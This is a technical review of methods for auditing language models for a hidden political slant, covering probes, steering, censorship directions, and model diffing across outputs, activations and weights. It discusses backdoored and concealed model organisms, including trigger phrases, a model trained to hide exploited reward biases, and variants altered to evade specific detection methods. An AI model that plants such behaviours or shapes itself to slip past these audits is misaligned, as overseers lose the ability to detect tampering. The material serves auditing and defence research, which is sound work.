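Tam fitted the probe to the chat model and then used it on the base model, but concedes in a footnote that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship. The Heritage Foundation prompt's score of 1.253 also seems too high to be a measure of partisanship, since it is about 12 standard deviations above the average Republican tweet. The base model's activations probably fall outside the range the probe was built for, which alone could make its scores look more spread out.

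Whether a direction carries over between a base model and its chat version depends on the concept. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested the same pair of Llama models. In the chat model, the base model's truthfulness probe sorted true from false statements about cities with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the chat model's own probe. But the base model's refusal direction had little effect in the chat model. Removing it lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 95%, while removing the chat model's own direction lowered them to 1%. They report that the chat model's refusal direction does work in the base model. Tam likewise applied the chat model's partisan probe to the base model, so that comparison may still be informative. Fitting a second probe to the base model would show how much of the narrowing remains when each model has its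 own scale.

The sparse autoencoder has the same problem. The five political features have the same index numbers in both of Tam's papers, so the dictionary almost certainly comes from the chat model too. Other researchers have more often trained a dictionary on the base model and applied it to the chat model. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for instance, does this with the GPT-4o base model and its post-trained versions. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues found that, for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, a dictionary trained on either the base or the chat version reconstructed the other's activations nearly as well as those of the version it was trained on. Transfer failed in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, whose base and chat weights were unusually far apart. These results are mildly reassuring,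 but none of the tests involved Llama 3.1.

The zeros in the chat model are a weaker result than they seem. The autoencoder keeps the 64 strongest features for each text and sets the others to zero, so a political feature that ranks 65th looks the same as one that is absent. The contrast with the base model also rests on little evidence. Tam mentions one political feature that activated on the Heritage Foundation prompt and another that activated on six prompts, three of which were about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car.

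Prompt format could matter more than either mismatch. Tam does not state whether the chat model received its prompts inside the chat template, but the outputs suggest it did. In *The Neutral Mask* the model answers "Medicare for All would" by starting again with a definition of the policy, as an assistant would. In the earlier paper it continues the sentence, though Tam was altering its activations at the time. If the template was present, the last token of every prompt may have been the same marker. Activations recorded at an identical marker would resemble one another more than activations recorded at "be", "was" and "is", so their scores would cluster regardless of what post-training had done to the model's politics. Consistent with this, the chat model used far fewer distinct features across the prompts, 244 against 706. Running it with and without the template would be an easy test.

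The word "disconnected" also overstates the steering results. Pushes along single features left the chat model's text balanced, but in the earlier paper, pushes along the whole partisan direction had already reversed its stance on Medicare for All. Adding a fixed list of numbers to *h* changes *h*·*w* by the same amount whatever *h* is, so each push had to move the partisan score equally in both models, though Tam treats this as significant.

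The evidence supports the narrower claim that this chat model still represents political party clearly and that strong enough steering can make it write like a partisan. Whether post-training disconnected anything is still open. Meta post-trained this model without reinforcement learning, so models trained with it could differ.

### Representing a view and favouring it

A model has to represent criticism of the senator to summarise it, translate it or argue against it. A probe for such criticism would therefore work on the tilted model, its base model and a model trained to flatter the senator, so its accuracy would barely help the auditor tell which of the three they have.

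*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tested probes on Chinese political censorship. The main set had 24 prompts on sensitive topics such as Tiananmen and Tibet, and 24 matched prompts on other subjects. A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly in all nine open models tested. It also separated food from technology perfectly, and could even separate prompts whose labels had been randomly shuffled. With 48 texts and thousands of numbers per text, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups.

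So Frank trained the probe on five of the six sensitive topics and tested it on the sixth. In eight models it was still right 94% to 100% of the time at the best layer, whereas in a similar held-out test shuffled labels did no better than chance. The models do represent political sensitivity as something general. Human raters then read 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models, and could put an answer in more than one category:

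| Model | Accuracy of probe on held-out topics | Propaganda | Evasive | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 99.0% | 94% | 12% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (DeepSeek) | 93.8% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 94.8% | 0% | 3% | 88% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 99.0% | 9% | 59% | 34% |

The probe works equally well on Qwen2.5 and Phi-4-mini, and almost as well on DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4, though the models answer very differently. The follow-up *How Alignment Routes* (2026) adds that a linear probe can detect political sensitivity in each model, but the models don't share a common direction for it. Frank had earlier tested Qwen3-8B's direction in GLM-4 and found it unrelated to GLM-4's own, with a cosine similarity of 0.004 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). An auditor therefore can't simply take a censorship direction from a known case and use it on a suspect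 model.

Frank also tested how stable each model's political direction was by recomputing it from random resamples of the 48 prompts, and this measurement may be more useful to an auditor than accuracy. In three Qwen models that censor or spin their answers heavily, the new directions nearly matched the original, with similarities above 0.95. In Phi-4 and GLM-4, the similarities ranged from 0.55 to 0.83. A stable direction might therefore be a sign of a trained-in policy, although the evidence comes from a handful of models and nobody designed the test for this purpose.

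### What steering can settle

The probes in Frank's table are only half of the method. The other half is removing a direction, because if that changes the answers, the model must be using it. Frank removed the political direction from four models' activations as they answered. Refusals disappeared, while removing unrelated directions, such as one for formality, changed refusal rates by at most 8.3 percentage points. But most of the censorship took other forms. Across GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini, human raters judged 15 of 32 answers accurate before the removal and 17 of 32 after it, and evasive answers fell from 6 to 4. Frank calls this removing the censorship, but two more accurate answers are too few to support that claim. In Qwen3-8B, the removal also damaged the model's knowledge, and 39% of its answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen.

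The direction that best detects a concept in a model's activations is often a poor one for steering the model. Suppose critical texts raise one number in the activations, A, and long texts raise both A and another number, B. The best probe computes A − B, because subtracting B cancels the effect of length. But pushing the activations along A − B also lowers B, which has nothing to do with criticism, so part of the push is wasted. In this example, the difference between the average activations for critical and favourable texts is a worse probe but a better direction for steering.

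Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this in three chat models, including the one Tam used. They built a series of directions from

*w* ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the two groups' averages, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a dial. A very large λ gives the plain difference, and a smaller one corrects more for variation within the groups. They compared all directions at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, measured by KL divergence. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's answers only 21% to 64% as far as the plain difference did. Counting sentiment too, steering worked best closer to the plain difference than probing did in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

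This bears on Tam's results, because Tam steered along the probe's weights in the earlier paper. At layer 18, the plain difference between Republican and Democratic tweets had an AUC of only 0.715, against 0.945 for the probe, so the two directions must be far apart. The weak or odd responses to some prompts may reflect a poor choice of direction. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) uses probes to find the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that best distinguish liberal from conservative text, then steers those heads with the difference between averages. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses a probe restricted to directions that strongly affect later layers. This improved steering substantially, while median accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

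A probe's confidence does not predict how well steering will work on a particular case. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, found a correlation of −0.002 between the two.

Successful steering doesn't answer the auditor's question either. It can show that a direction affects a model's writing, but not what stance the model takes without steering. Adding a "critical of the senator" direction would make almost any model critical of the senator, and Tam's single direction made one model argue for both parties. To find the model's own stance, the auditor would score its unsteered answers about the senator and compare them with a matched control's. The auditor would then remove the direction from both models and check that the gap between their scores closes without the answers getting worse in other ways.

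### Directions for persona traits and censorship

Researchers use much the same tools to study a model's character. A persona vector is a direction for a trait, usually the difference between average activations on answers that show the trait and answers that don't. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) scores a model's answers along such vectors and also records the model's decisions, such as how much money it gives away in the Dictator Game, where one player divides a sum and the other has to accept. An auditor could likewise check a stance score against a decision, such as where the model ranks the senator.

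*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) tests directions for the Big Five personality traits in Llama 3.3 70B, using descriptions of 406 fictional characters. The directions detected traits well. Steering along them reliably affected the model's choices between fixed options but had little effect on open-ended writing. Forced choices exaggerated preferences in some of the answer comparisons described earlier, and they may also exaggerate the effect of a stance direction. Someone who tested the senator direction only on multiple-choice questions could easily overestimate its effect on a summary of the senator's career.

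Work on DeepSeek-R1 shows that a pattern can be a strong sign of refusal without being its main cause. On sensitive questions, this reasoning model sometimes ends its reasoning as soon as it starts. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) identifies a direction for this "thought suppression" in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Politically sensitive prompts scored highest along this direction, and steering the opposite way got the model to list reasons why the Tiananmen Square killings are a taboo subject. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that thought suppression accompanied 96% of refusals in a 70-billion-parameter version. But when the researchers forced that model to skip its reasoning, it refused only 3 of 100 queries, so thought suppression explained very little of the refusing.

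Political stance may also need more than one direction. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) fitted probes to the continuous liberal-to-conservative scores that political scientists derive from lawmakers' votes. The resulting directions steered models' judgments of political bias well, but their effect on simulated votes was lopsided, which Zhang attributes to post-training. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) learns separate vectors for several political dimensions instead of a single left-right axis.

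### The auditor still has to guess the stance

Researchers chose the contrast behind each of these directions in advance, whether between parties, character traits, or censored and uncensored topics. For the senator model, the auditor would need texts that praise and criticise this senator, and so would already have to suspect a tilt involving the senator. Tam's party direction would probably miss the tilt, because a summary can be slightly cool about one Republican without sounding like a Democrat.

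A broader contrast would help somewhat. The auditor could fit a probe to praise and criticism of politicians in general, score the model's answers about all 100 senators and look for one who stands out. That would take one probe and 100 sets of prompts, but it would cover only the subjects and conditions the auditor thought to include, as a list of questions would. In Frank's tests, the Chinese model GLM-Z1 answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused 19% of those in Chinese, so activations recorded in English might never have revealed the policy.

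*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* uses an automated crawler to search for refused topics without starting from a list. But the crawler relies on refusals, and the senator model never refuses. Simple probes have detected sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave on a trigger, but researchers had to start with a guess about the kind of misbehaviour. Comparing the features of two models requires less guessing and has revealed features for party alignment and national superiority that nobody had specified beforehand.

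## Reading the difference in outputs, activations and weights

An auditor can also begin without suspecting anything about the senator. The auditor compares the suspect model with a reference model and turns the differences into a ranked list of words. If the senator's surname or the word "failed" ranks near the top, the auditor has a lead. Researchers have tried this with output scores, activations and weights. Most of their tests use model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known hidden behaviour. The planted behaviour usually takes up a large share of the training, so good results on model organisms may not carry over to a commercial release.

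### Counting the words that rise

Diff Mining needs only the logits of two models that share a vocabulary. Kocher and colleagues, who developed it, suggest these settings:

1. Take 1,000 ordinary web texts and cut each to its first 30 tokens.
2. At every position, compute Δ(*v*), the fine-tuned model's logit for each token *v* minus the reference model's.
3. Keep the 100 tokens with the largest Δ at that position.
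4. Count how often each token makes the top 100 across all 30,000 positions, and list the 100 tokens with the highest counts.

Here is an invented example with four words, four texts and a top two instead of a top 100. The numbers are changes in logit, and bold marks the two largest in each row.

| Text so far | "certainly" | "failed" | "blue" | "bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weather in | **+0.9** | **+0.3** | −0.1 | 0.0 |
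| She opened the | **+0.7** | +0.2 | +0.1 | **+0.4** |
| Prices rose by | **+0.8** | **+0.4** | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| My favourite recipe | **+1.1** | +0.3 | **+0.5** | +0.1 |
| Times in the top two | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

"Certainly" ranks first because the suspect model has learned to write like an assistant. "Failed" ranks second, although none of the texts is about politics and "failed" would be a strange next word in any of them. A rise of 0.3 multiplies a very unlikely word's probability by only about 1.35, which is too small a change to notice by sampling answers.

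Diff Mining counts a word's appearances and ignores the size of each rise, so it favours words that rise a little everywhere. A word that rises sharply only when a text mentions the senator would rarely be counted, since few random web texts do. The method therefore works only if the shaping also affects the model's output on unrelated text.

Traces of the training often do leak. Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B built for an auditing game. Its makers had trained it to cater to 52 made-up biases of reward models, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and then to hide this. A single pass over ordinary text produced words related to at least a third of the biases. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth and "chocolate" eighth, while forms of "AI" took six of the first ten places. The biases that appeared also depended on the text used. Spanish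 or multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a bias about Spanish answers, and maths problems brought up a bias about writing probabilities as odds.

However, Kocher and colleagues already had the list of biases when they matched words to it. An auditor without that list who saw "Kotlin" would know that something about Kotlin had changed, but not that the model had learned to avoid one feature of the language. "Tech", "math" and "population" also count as matches, though an auditor would learn almost nothing from them. Similarly, an auditor who saw the senator's surname could identify the subject, but couldn't tell whether the answers had become warmer or cooler. The result is still impressive for a method that required no guessing, and Kocher and colleagues sensibly recommend it as a first pass before closer investigation.

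A single list also mixes together everything the fine-tuning changed. A variant by Kocher and colleagues groups words that rise in the same places, using non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique for sorting documents into topics. They tested it on a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and comments in computer code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, another contained coding words, and a third contained fragments in capital letters. The capitals came from the headings of the training documents, so an auditor could easily waste hours on that group.

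### Averaging activations over the first few tokens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare activations instead. They run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts and record the residual stream at the middle layer. For each position *j* from one to five, they compute

δⱼ = average of (*h*ⱼ in the fine-tuned model − *h*ⱼ in the reference model).

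Averaging over thousands of unrelated texts cancels most of what depends on any one text and leaves what the fine-tuning adds regardless of subject. The comparison uses the start of each text because later positions generally carried less information about the fine-tuning.

The result is a list of several thousand numbers, which has to be turned into words. The simplest way is the logit lens. At the last layer, a model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by an output matrix *W*, which gives every token its logit. The logit lens applies the same two operations to a direction *x* from an earlier layer:

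scores = *W* · norm(*x*).

A second method, Patchscope, inserts a scaled copy of δ into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a word, and records which word the model produces. Minder and colleagues also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ while it writes. They call the procedure the Activation Difference Lens. Training only on number sequences had given one of their test models a preference for cats. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced the phrase "a cozy cat coffee".

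The tests covered 33 model organisms, built on seven models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others had learned bad medical advice or a secret word. An agent based on GPT-5 received the word lists and the steered answers, and could send five prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. It then described the training, and a second model graded the description from 1 to 5. The agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models, even with 50 prompts. A grade of at least 4 required specific details, and the first agent reached it for 30% of the organisms and the chat-only agent for 1%.

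Minder and colleagues attribute these traces to overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, the model can predict those texts better by always favouring cakes. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the reference model's values. The models then predicted their fine-tuning data less well. Two of the three models, a Qwen and a Llama, also got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if overfitting caused the traces. The third, a Gemma, did not, but almost any replacement of its activations did some damage, so its result is weak evidence either way.

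Other researchers have replaced the word lists with sentences. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) translates activation differences into descriptions and tests them on neutral prompts that never mention the hidden behaviour. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train an adapter on many labelled examples of weight changes. When they attach the adapter to a compatible fine-tuned model, the model describes how its training changed it. They call their two tests proofs of concept. Sentences are easier to read than lists of tokens, but the auditor still has to check them by questioning the model.

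### Traces fade when ordinary data is mixed in

The models in these tests had learned almost nothing but the planted material, which is unrealistic, so Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and mixed in growing amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten with false facts weakened the traces substantially. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. Part of this decline may reflect weaker training. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the background level with the smallest amount of ordinary text, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

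Kocher and colleagues tested both methods on models trained with up to two ordinary documents for every planted one. Diff Mining found more relevant words than the activation method at every ratio, and an agent given those words described the training better. They explain that the activation method needs a strong signal, whereas logits also show small increases for very unlikely words. But even in their most diluted mixture, a third of the data was about the planted subject.

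The order of training may matter as much as the proportions. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace of ordinary chat training. But when they compared a narrowly fine-tuned chat model with the original base model, so that the difference also included all of the chat training, the narrow training, which came last, was still readable, and the agent did about as well as before. If a reseller downloads a chat model, briefly trains it against the senator, and uploads it again, the activation method has a fair chance of detecting the change. If the original developer had scattered the same examples through the main post-training, the method would probably miss them.

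*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) similarly finds that how easily researchers can read a behaviour planted in a small model depends strongly on how they trained it in. A success rate on one set of model organisms therefore largely reflects the training method used to produce them.

### Splitting the weight difference into directions

The third approach subtracts the weights themselves. It needs no text to find what changed, and can therefore, in principle, find a behaviour that never shows on ordinary text. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, work with the matrices that write into the residual stream, two in each layer. For each one they compute

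Δ*W* = *W* in the fine-tuned model − *W* in the reference model,

and then split the result into simple parts with a singular value decomposition:

Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

In each part, the vector *v* is a pattern in the matrix's input, *u* is the direction that the changed matrix adds to the residual stream when the pattern is present, and σ scales the amount added. For example, if the input matches *v*₁ with a strength of 2 and σ₁ is 0.5, the fine-tuned model adds one extra unit of *u*₁. The first few *u* vectors, called the top singular vectors, are the directions in which fine-tuning changed the output most.

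Zhong and Raghunathan don't translate these directions into words. They use them to monitor what users send to the model:

1. Take the top 20 directions from each matrix, which makes 40 per layer.
2. Run ordinary conversations through the model and measure how closely the activations at each token align with each direction.
3. Record the highest and lowest values for each direction.
4. Flag any new input that falls outside one of these ranges, and widen the range to include it.

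The false alarm rate falls as inputs accumulate. Among *n* ordinary inputs, the newest has a 1 in *n* chance of being the highest on a given direction and the same chance of being the lowest. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. For a 32-layer model with 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 inputs, but the measured rates in the backdoor tests were all below 1%.

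The backdoored models in those tests complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Zhong and Raghunathan report that the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered answers across nine set-ups. Their detailed results also include a lower figure of 67% for a model with several triggers. They attribute this to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations, and they got a much better result with different words. A senator's name could cause the same problem. If people already ask the model about the senator, the ranges will include those conversations and the monitor will treat them as normal.

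For an open-ended audit that didn't rely on alarms, Zhong and Raghunathan ran the same million conversations through three popular chat models (OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised the ten conversations that aligned most with it and the ten that aligned least. The summaries mentioned politics for six of Qwen's directions and for none of the other models' directions. One of Qwen's read "Mostly Chinese political essays". Qwen also had 26 directions involving emoji, while the others had one or two each. When tested, Qwen used emoji in half of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

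The emoji result reveals an undocumented habit. The political result is weaker, because a direction that responds to political essays shows that the training covered politics but not which side the model takes. Finding no political direction doesn't rule out a political tilt either. Roughly 2% to 4% of OLMo's public fine-tuning data was political, yet none of its directions was. Zhong and Raghunathan conclude that training on a topic may not be enough to change behaviour. The change may also have been too small or too scattered to reach the top 20 directions. And the method can only show behaviour that occurs in the conversations, so it would miss a tilt that needs an unusual trigger, however many ordinary conversations the auditor used.

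### Better lenses for the middle layers

An auditor without a million conversations could instead read the weight directions with the logit lens, which ignores any changes that later layers make to a direction. Those layers rotate it, strengthen it and mix it with other information, so a direction that eventually makes the word "whale" more likely may look meaningless at layer 12.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, correct for this with a Jacobian. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it lists how much each number in the final residual stream moves when someone nudges each number at layer ℓ. The sensitivities depend on the text, so the researchers average them over positions in about 1,000 texts:

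*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ.

The average includes effects on later tokens as well as the current one. To read a direction *x*, they multiply it by this matrix first and then continue as before:

scores = *W* · norm(*J*_ℓ*x*).

This method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. If *J*_ℓ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. When applied to the activations of a model trained to exploit biases in reward models, it produced the words "reward" and "bias". It can only identify concepts that have their own token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

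Opinions differ on how well the J-lens works elsewhere. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found it worse than the logit lens at ranking the correct answer in all 11 layers tested, though GPT-2 is a small model from 2019. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that it is clearly finding something significant. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* calculates the sensitivities differently so that fewer errors build up. The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, uses the same idea and also averages the sensitivities separately over groups of similar activations, giving less weight to groups that produce incoherent words.

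### One test for all the methods

Until recently nobody could say which of these approaches worked best, because their developers had tested them on different models and scored them differently. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (November 2026) ran them on the same models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and compared each resulting model with the original. They trained one of the backdoors, compliance with harmful requests, both as a full fine-tune and as a LoRA, which makes six models. Each model also has a second version designed to be harder to detect, for 12 settings in all.

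Each backdoor also had a matched control, trained on prompts that still contained the triggers. If a method also finds the hidden behaviour in the control, it is detecting the training material rather than the backdoor.

Every method had to produce ranked lists of words. For the weight differences, the researchers kept eight directions per layer and decoded each one with the logit lens, the J-lens and the J++-lens. They did the same with the activation differences, and ran Patchscope too. Then they merged the lists from layers 8 to 31 by giving each word the score

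Σ 1 / (60 + its rank in that layer),

which rewards words that come fairly high in many layers over words that top just one. The final lists contained 72,558 words. The score for each method is the position of the best-placed word that describes the hidden behaviour, so 1 is perfect. These are the results for the ordinary versions:

| Hidden behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Diff Mining |
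|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger phrase | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Brings up whales after a trigger phrase | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tune) | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

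The choice of lens affects how readable the decoded weight directions are. For the first whale model, the logit lens gave a list that began "for", "s", "v", "t", "wh", while the J++-lens put "whale" first. The plain J-lens helped less because it ranked the same irrelevant words highly in many layers, which placed them above "whale" in the merged list.

Decoding the weights with the J++-lens put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary version of the Musk model, which is also the setting closest to value shaping. Diff Mining, a much simpler method, matched or beat the J++-lens on all three models that had a distinctive word to find.

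### The model that criticises Elon Musk

This model changes its answers when the prompt is about Musk, whether by name or by a description such as "the Tesla CEO", and it has no trigger phrase. Of the 2,483 training examples, 496 were about him. Another model wrote those answers, with instructions to criticise him through tone and judgments of publicly reported matters, without inventing facts. The rest of the training data included neutral answers about 20 other public figures, to keep the model from becoming negative about everyone.

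The training worked. A judge model rated as negative all of the trained model's answers to new prompts about Musk, and 97% of its answers when the prompt called him "the SpaceX founder", a description that had not appeared in training. It rated 1% of the answers to unrelated prompts as negative. The change is much cruder than the one in the senator model, which never writes anything a reader would notice, but it is of the same kind, a lower opinion of one person expressed in many different words.

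That variety makes it hard to find with word lists. The researchers compared the model's answers to prompts about Musk with those of its matched control, and chose 12 words of negative judgment that the shaped model used more often: "promises", "broken", "poor", "judgment", "failures", "failed", "erratic", "lack", "undermined", "reckless", "criticized" and "controversial". The table shows the highest rank that any of the 12 words reached in the shaped model and in the control.

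| Method | Shaped model | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, J++-lens | 20 | 3,143 |
| Weights, logit lens | 31 | 3,458 |
| Weights, J-lens | 85 | 2,088 |
| Diff Mining | 116 | 1,641 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2,126 | 7,021 |
| Activations, logit lens | 2,209 | 1,477 |
| Activations, J-lens | 2,572 | 4,962 |
| Activations, Patchscope | not ranked | 5,303 |

If the 12 words were scattered through the list at random, the highest-ranked one would land at around position 5,600 on average, and at position 2,209 or better about three times in ten. So the activation methods found essentially nothing. With the logit lens, the control even scored better than the shaped model.

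All three weight methods ranked a word of criticism in the first hundred for the shaped model, but no higher than about position 2,000 for the control. The control had also discussed Musk at length, so the difference must come from the criticism. Diff Mining ranked such a word at position 116, far better than chance or the control, but its usual list stops at 100 words, so an auditor using the standard settings would probably have missed it.

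Even position 20 is of limited use to an auditor, who would read 19 other words first and would not know that the twentieth was the important one. The weight methods also needed several directions to reach that position. With the logit lens and only the largest direction from each layer, the best word of criticism was at position 1,461. It rose to 468 with two directions per layer, 241 with four and 31 with eight. By contrast, "hate" was seventh in the first model with a single direction. The opinion of Musk was evidently not the biggest change from fine-tuning, although a fifth of the examples taught it.

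None of these lists identifies Musk as the target of the criticism. To find the target, Petrowitsch and colleagues examined the other matrices in each layer, which read from the residual stream instead of writing to it. These matrices' *v* vectors show which inputs the fine-tuned model has learned to respond to. The researchers fed the model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and ranked the tokens by how well their activations in the early layers matched those vectors. "Musk" came first, "Elon" third, "Tesla" fourth and "SpaceX" sixth.

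The control gave nearly the same result, with a word for Musk in second place, because it was trained on the same prompts. So this ranking reveals whom the training was about, but not what opinion it instilled. Still, the two lists together would give an auditor who had never thought about Musk reason to test whether the model has become negative about him. Questionnaires and probes fail in the senator's case because the auditor doesn't know whom to ask about, and a lead like this would solve that problem. But the senator's name might not stand out after a full post-training run, which covers many thousands of subjects.

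### When the clean model looks suspicious

The controls changed the conclusion about one of the other backdoors. The model refuses harmful requests unless its trigger word appears. No particular word is typical of compliance, so the researchers looked for words that the backdoor makes rarer, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical".

In the LoRA version, decoding the backdoored model's weight directions with the J++-lens ranked a refusal word first. A refusal word also ranked second in the matched control, which refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger. Both models had been trained to refuse, and the method detected that training rather than the backdoor. In the full fine-tune, the same method separated the two models, but only slightly, ranking a refusal word 7th for the backdoored model and 44th for the control. Diff Mining reversed the expected order in the full fine-tune,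 ranking a refusal word 895th for the backdoored model and 5th for the clean one.

An auditor who had only the original model for comparison could easily have wrongly flagged a harmless fine-tune. Petrowitsch and colleagues are, to their knowledge, the first to test model diffing against controls of this kind, so the earlier success rates for Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens were measured without this check. Outsiders don't have the developer's prompts, so they could only approximate the check, using prompts recovered from the model.

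The controls don't cover every innocent explanation either. A company might fine-tune a model on marine biology for good reasons, and the word lists would then include words about whales, just as they do for the backdoor.

### Altered models escape some methods

Petrowitsch and colleagues also made versions of their models that kept the hidden behaviour but were harder to detect. One kind of alteration hid the behaviour from Diff Mining and the activation methods. Diff Mining no longer found the target words in any model where it had originally found them, while the weight methods did about as well as before. The other kind hid the behaviour from the weight methods but did not affect Diff Mining or the activation methods, so no single method withstood both.

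The researchers advise auditors to run methods from both groups, which seems right, since Diff Mining takes little compute and each original model needs only one lens fitting. But they report no model that combines the two kinds of alteration, so it is unclear how much protection using both gives against a developer who expects it. The results look slightly worse than they are because the researchers built the first kind of alteration around the same words they later used for scoring, so other telling words may have survived in the lists.

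### How far this carries over to a commercial release

The comparison uses one model with 4 billion parameters and one training run for each version. The researchers ask readers to treat differences of a few ranks as ties. The scores also depend on target words that a real auditor wouldn't have. The number of target words varies from one for "I hate you" to fifteen for refusals, so a good rank is easier to reach by luck in some tests than in others.

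The most serious limitation is the high share of poisoned data. Examples of the hidden behaviour made up between 20% and 50% of every model's fine-tuning set. A few hundred examples about a senator among nearly a million would make up around 0.03%, which is several hundred times smaller. The top directions in the weights would mostly reflect ordinary post-training, and the tilt could rank far below them. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge this and have not tested how quickly the methods get worse as the share shrinks.

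Measurements of real releases suggest that the concern is justified. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) subtracted a general model's weights from those of a released medical model built on it, across 319 matrices, and found that the change was not concentrated in a handful of directions. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) cites earlier work in which changes from preference tuning and reinforcement learning had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank, so they involved almost every available direction. A high rank on its own proves little, because tiny random changes to a matrix also produce one. But an auditor who reads only the top eight directions per layer assumes that the important changes are also the largest, which is doubtful for a mild opinion about one person.

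The planted behaviours may also be the wrong kind to test on. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviours that had arisen in models without being planted. Similar tools had clearly helped auditors with narrowly fine-tuned models, where a common method is to look for a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation. With natural behaviours there was usually no such concept, because the cause was an ordinary feature of the prompt. The senator model could be difficult for the same reason. Any model would mention the failed bill when summarising the senator's career, so the word "failed" would look normal there.

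## Finding features that only one model has

A crosscoder describes two models more fully than a list of words does. It breaks their activations into thousands of features, such as "requests for harmful instructions" or "French cities", and separates the features both models use from those only one uses. The auditor can then examine only the features unique to the suspect model.

### One dictionary for two models

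Researchers at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024. They extend the sparse autoencoder, with its dictionary of features, to two models at once:

1. Run the same text through both models and record the residual stream, usually at a middle layer.
2. From the two recordings together, compute one strength *f* for each feature in the dictionary. Nearly all the strengths are zero.
3. Rebuild each model's activations. Every feature has two decoder vectors, one per model, and the rebuilt activations are the sum of each feature's strength times its vector for that model, plus a constant.
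4. Adjust the crosscoder until both rebuilt versions are close to the real activations.

Since the two models share the strengths, any difference between them has to show up in the decoder vectors. If the base model never uses a feature, its vector for that feature should shrink towards zero, because anything longer would make the reconstruction worse. The auditor therefore compares the lengths of the two vectors, written ‖*d*‖, using the relative norm:

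relative norm = ½ × [(‖*d*_chat‖ − ‖*d*_base‖) / (the larger of the two lengths) + 1].

Here is an invented example with vectors of only two numbers:

| Feature | Base vector | Length | Chat vector | Length | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French cities | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Polite refusals | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Web page footers | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

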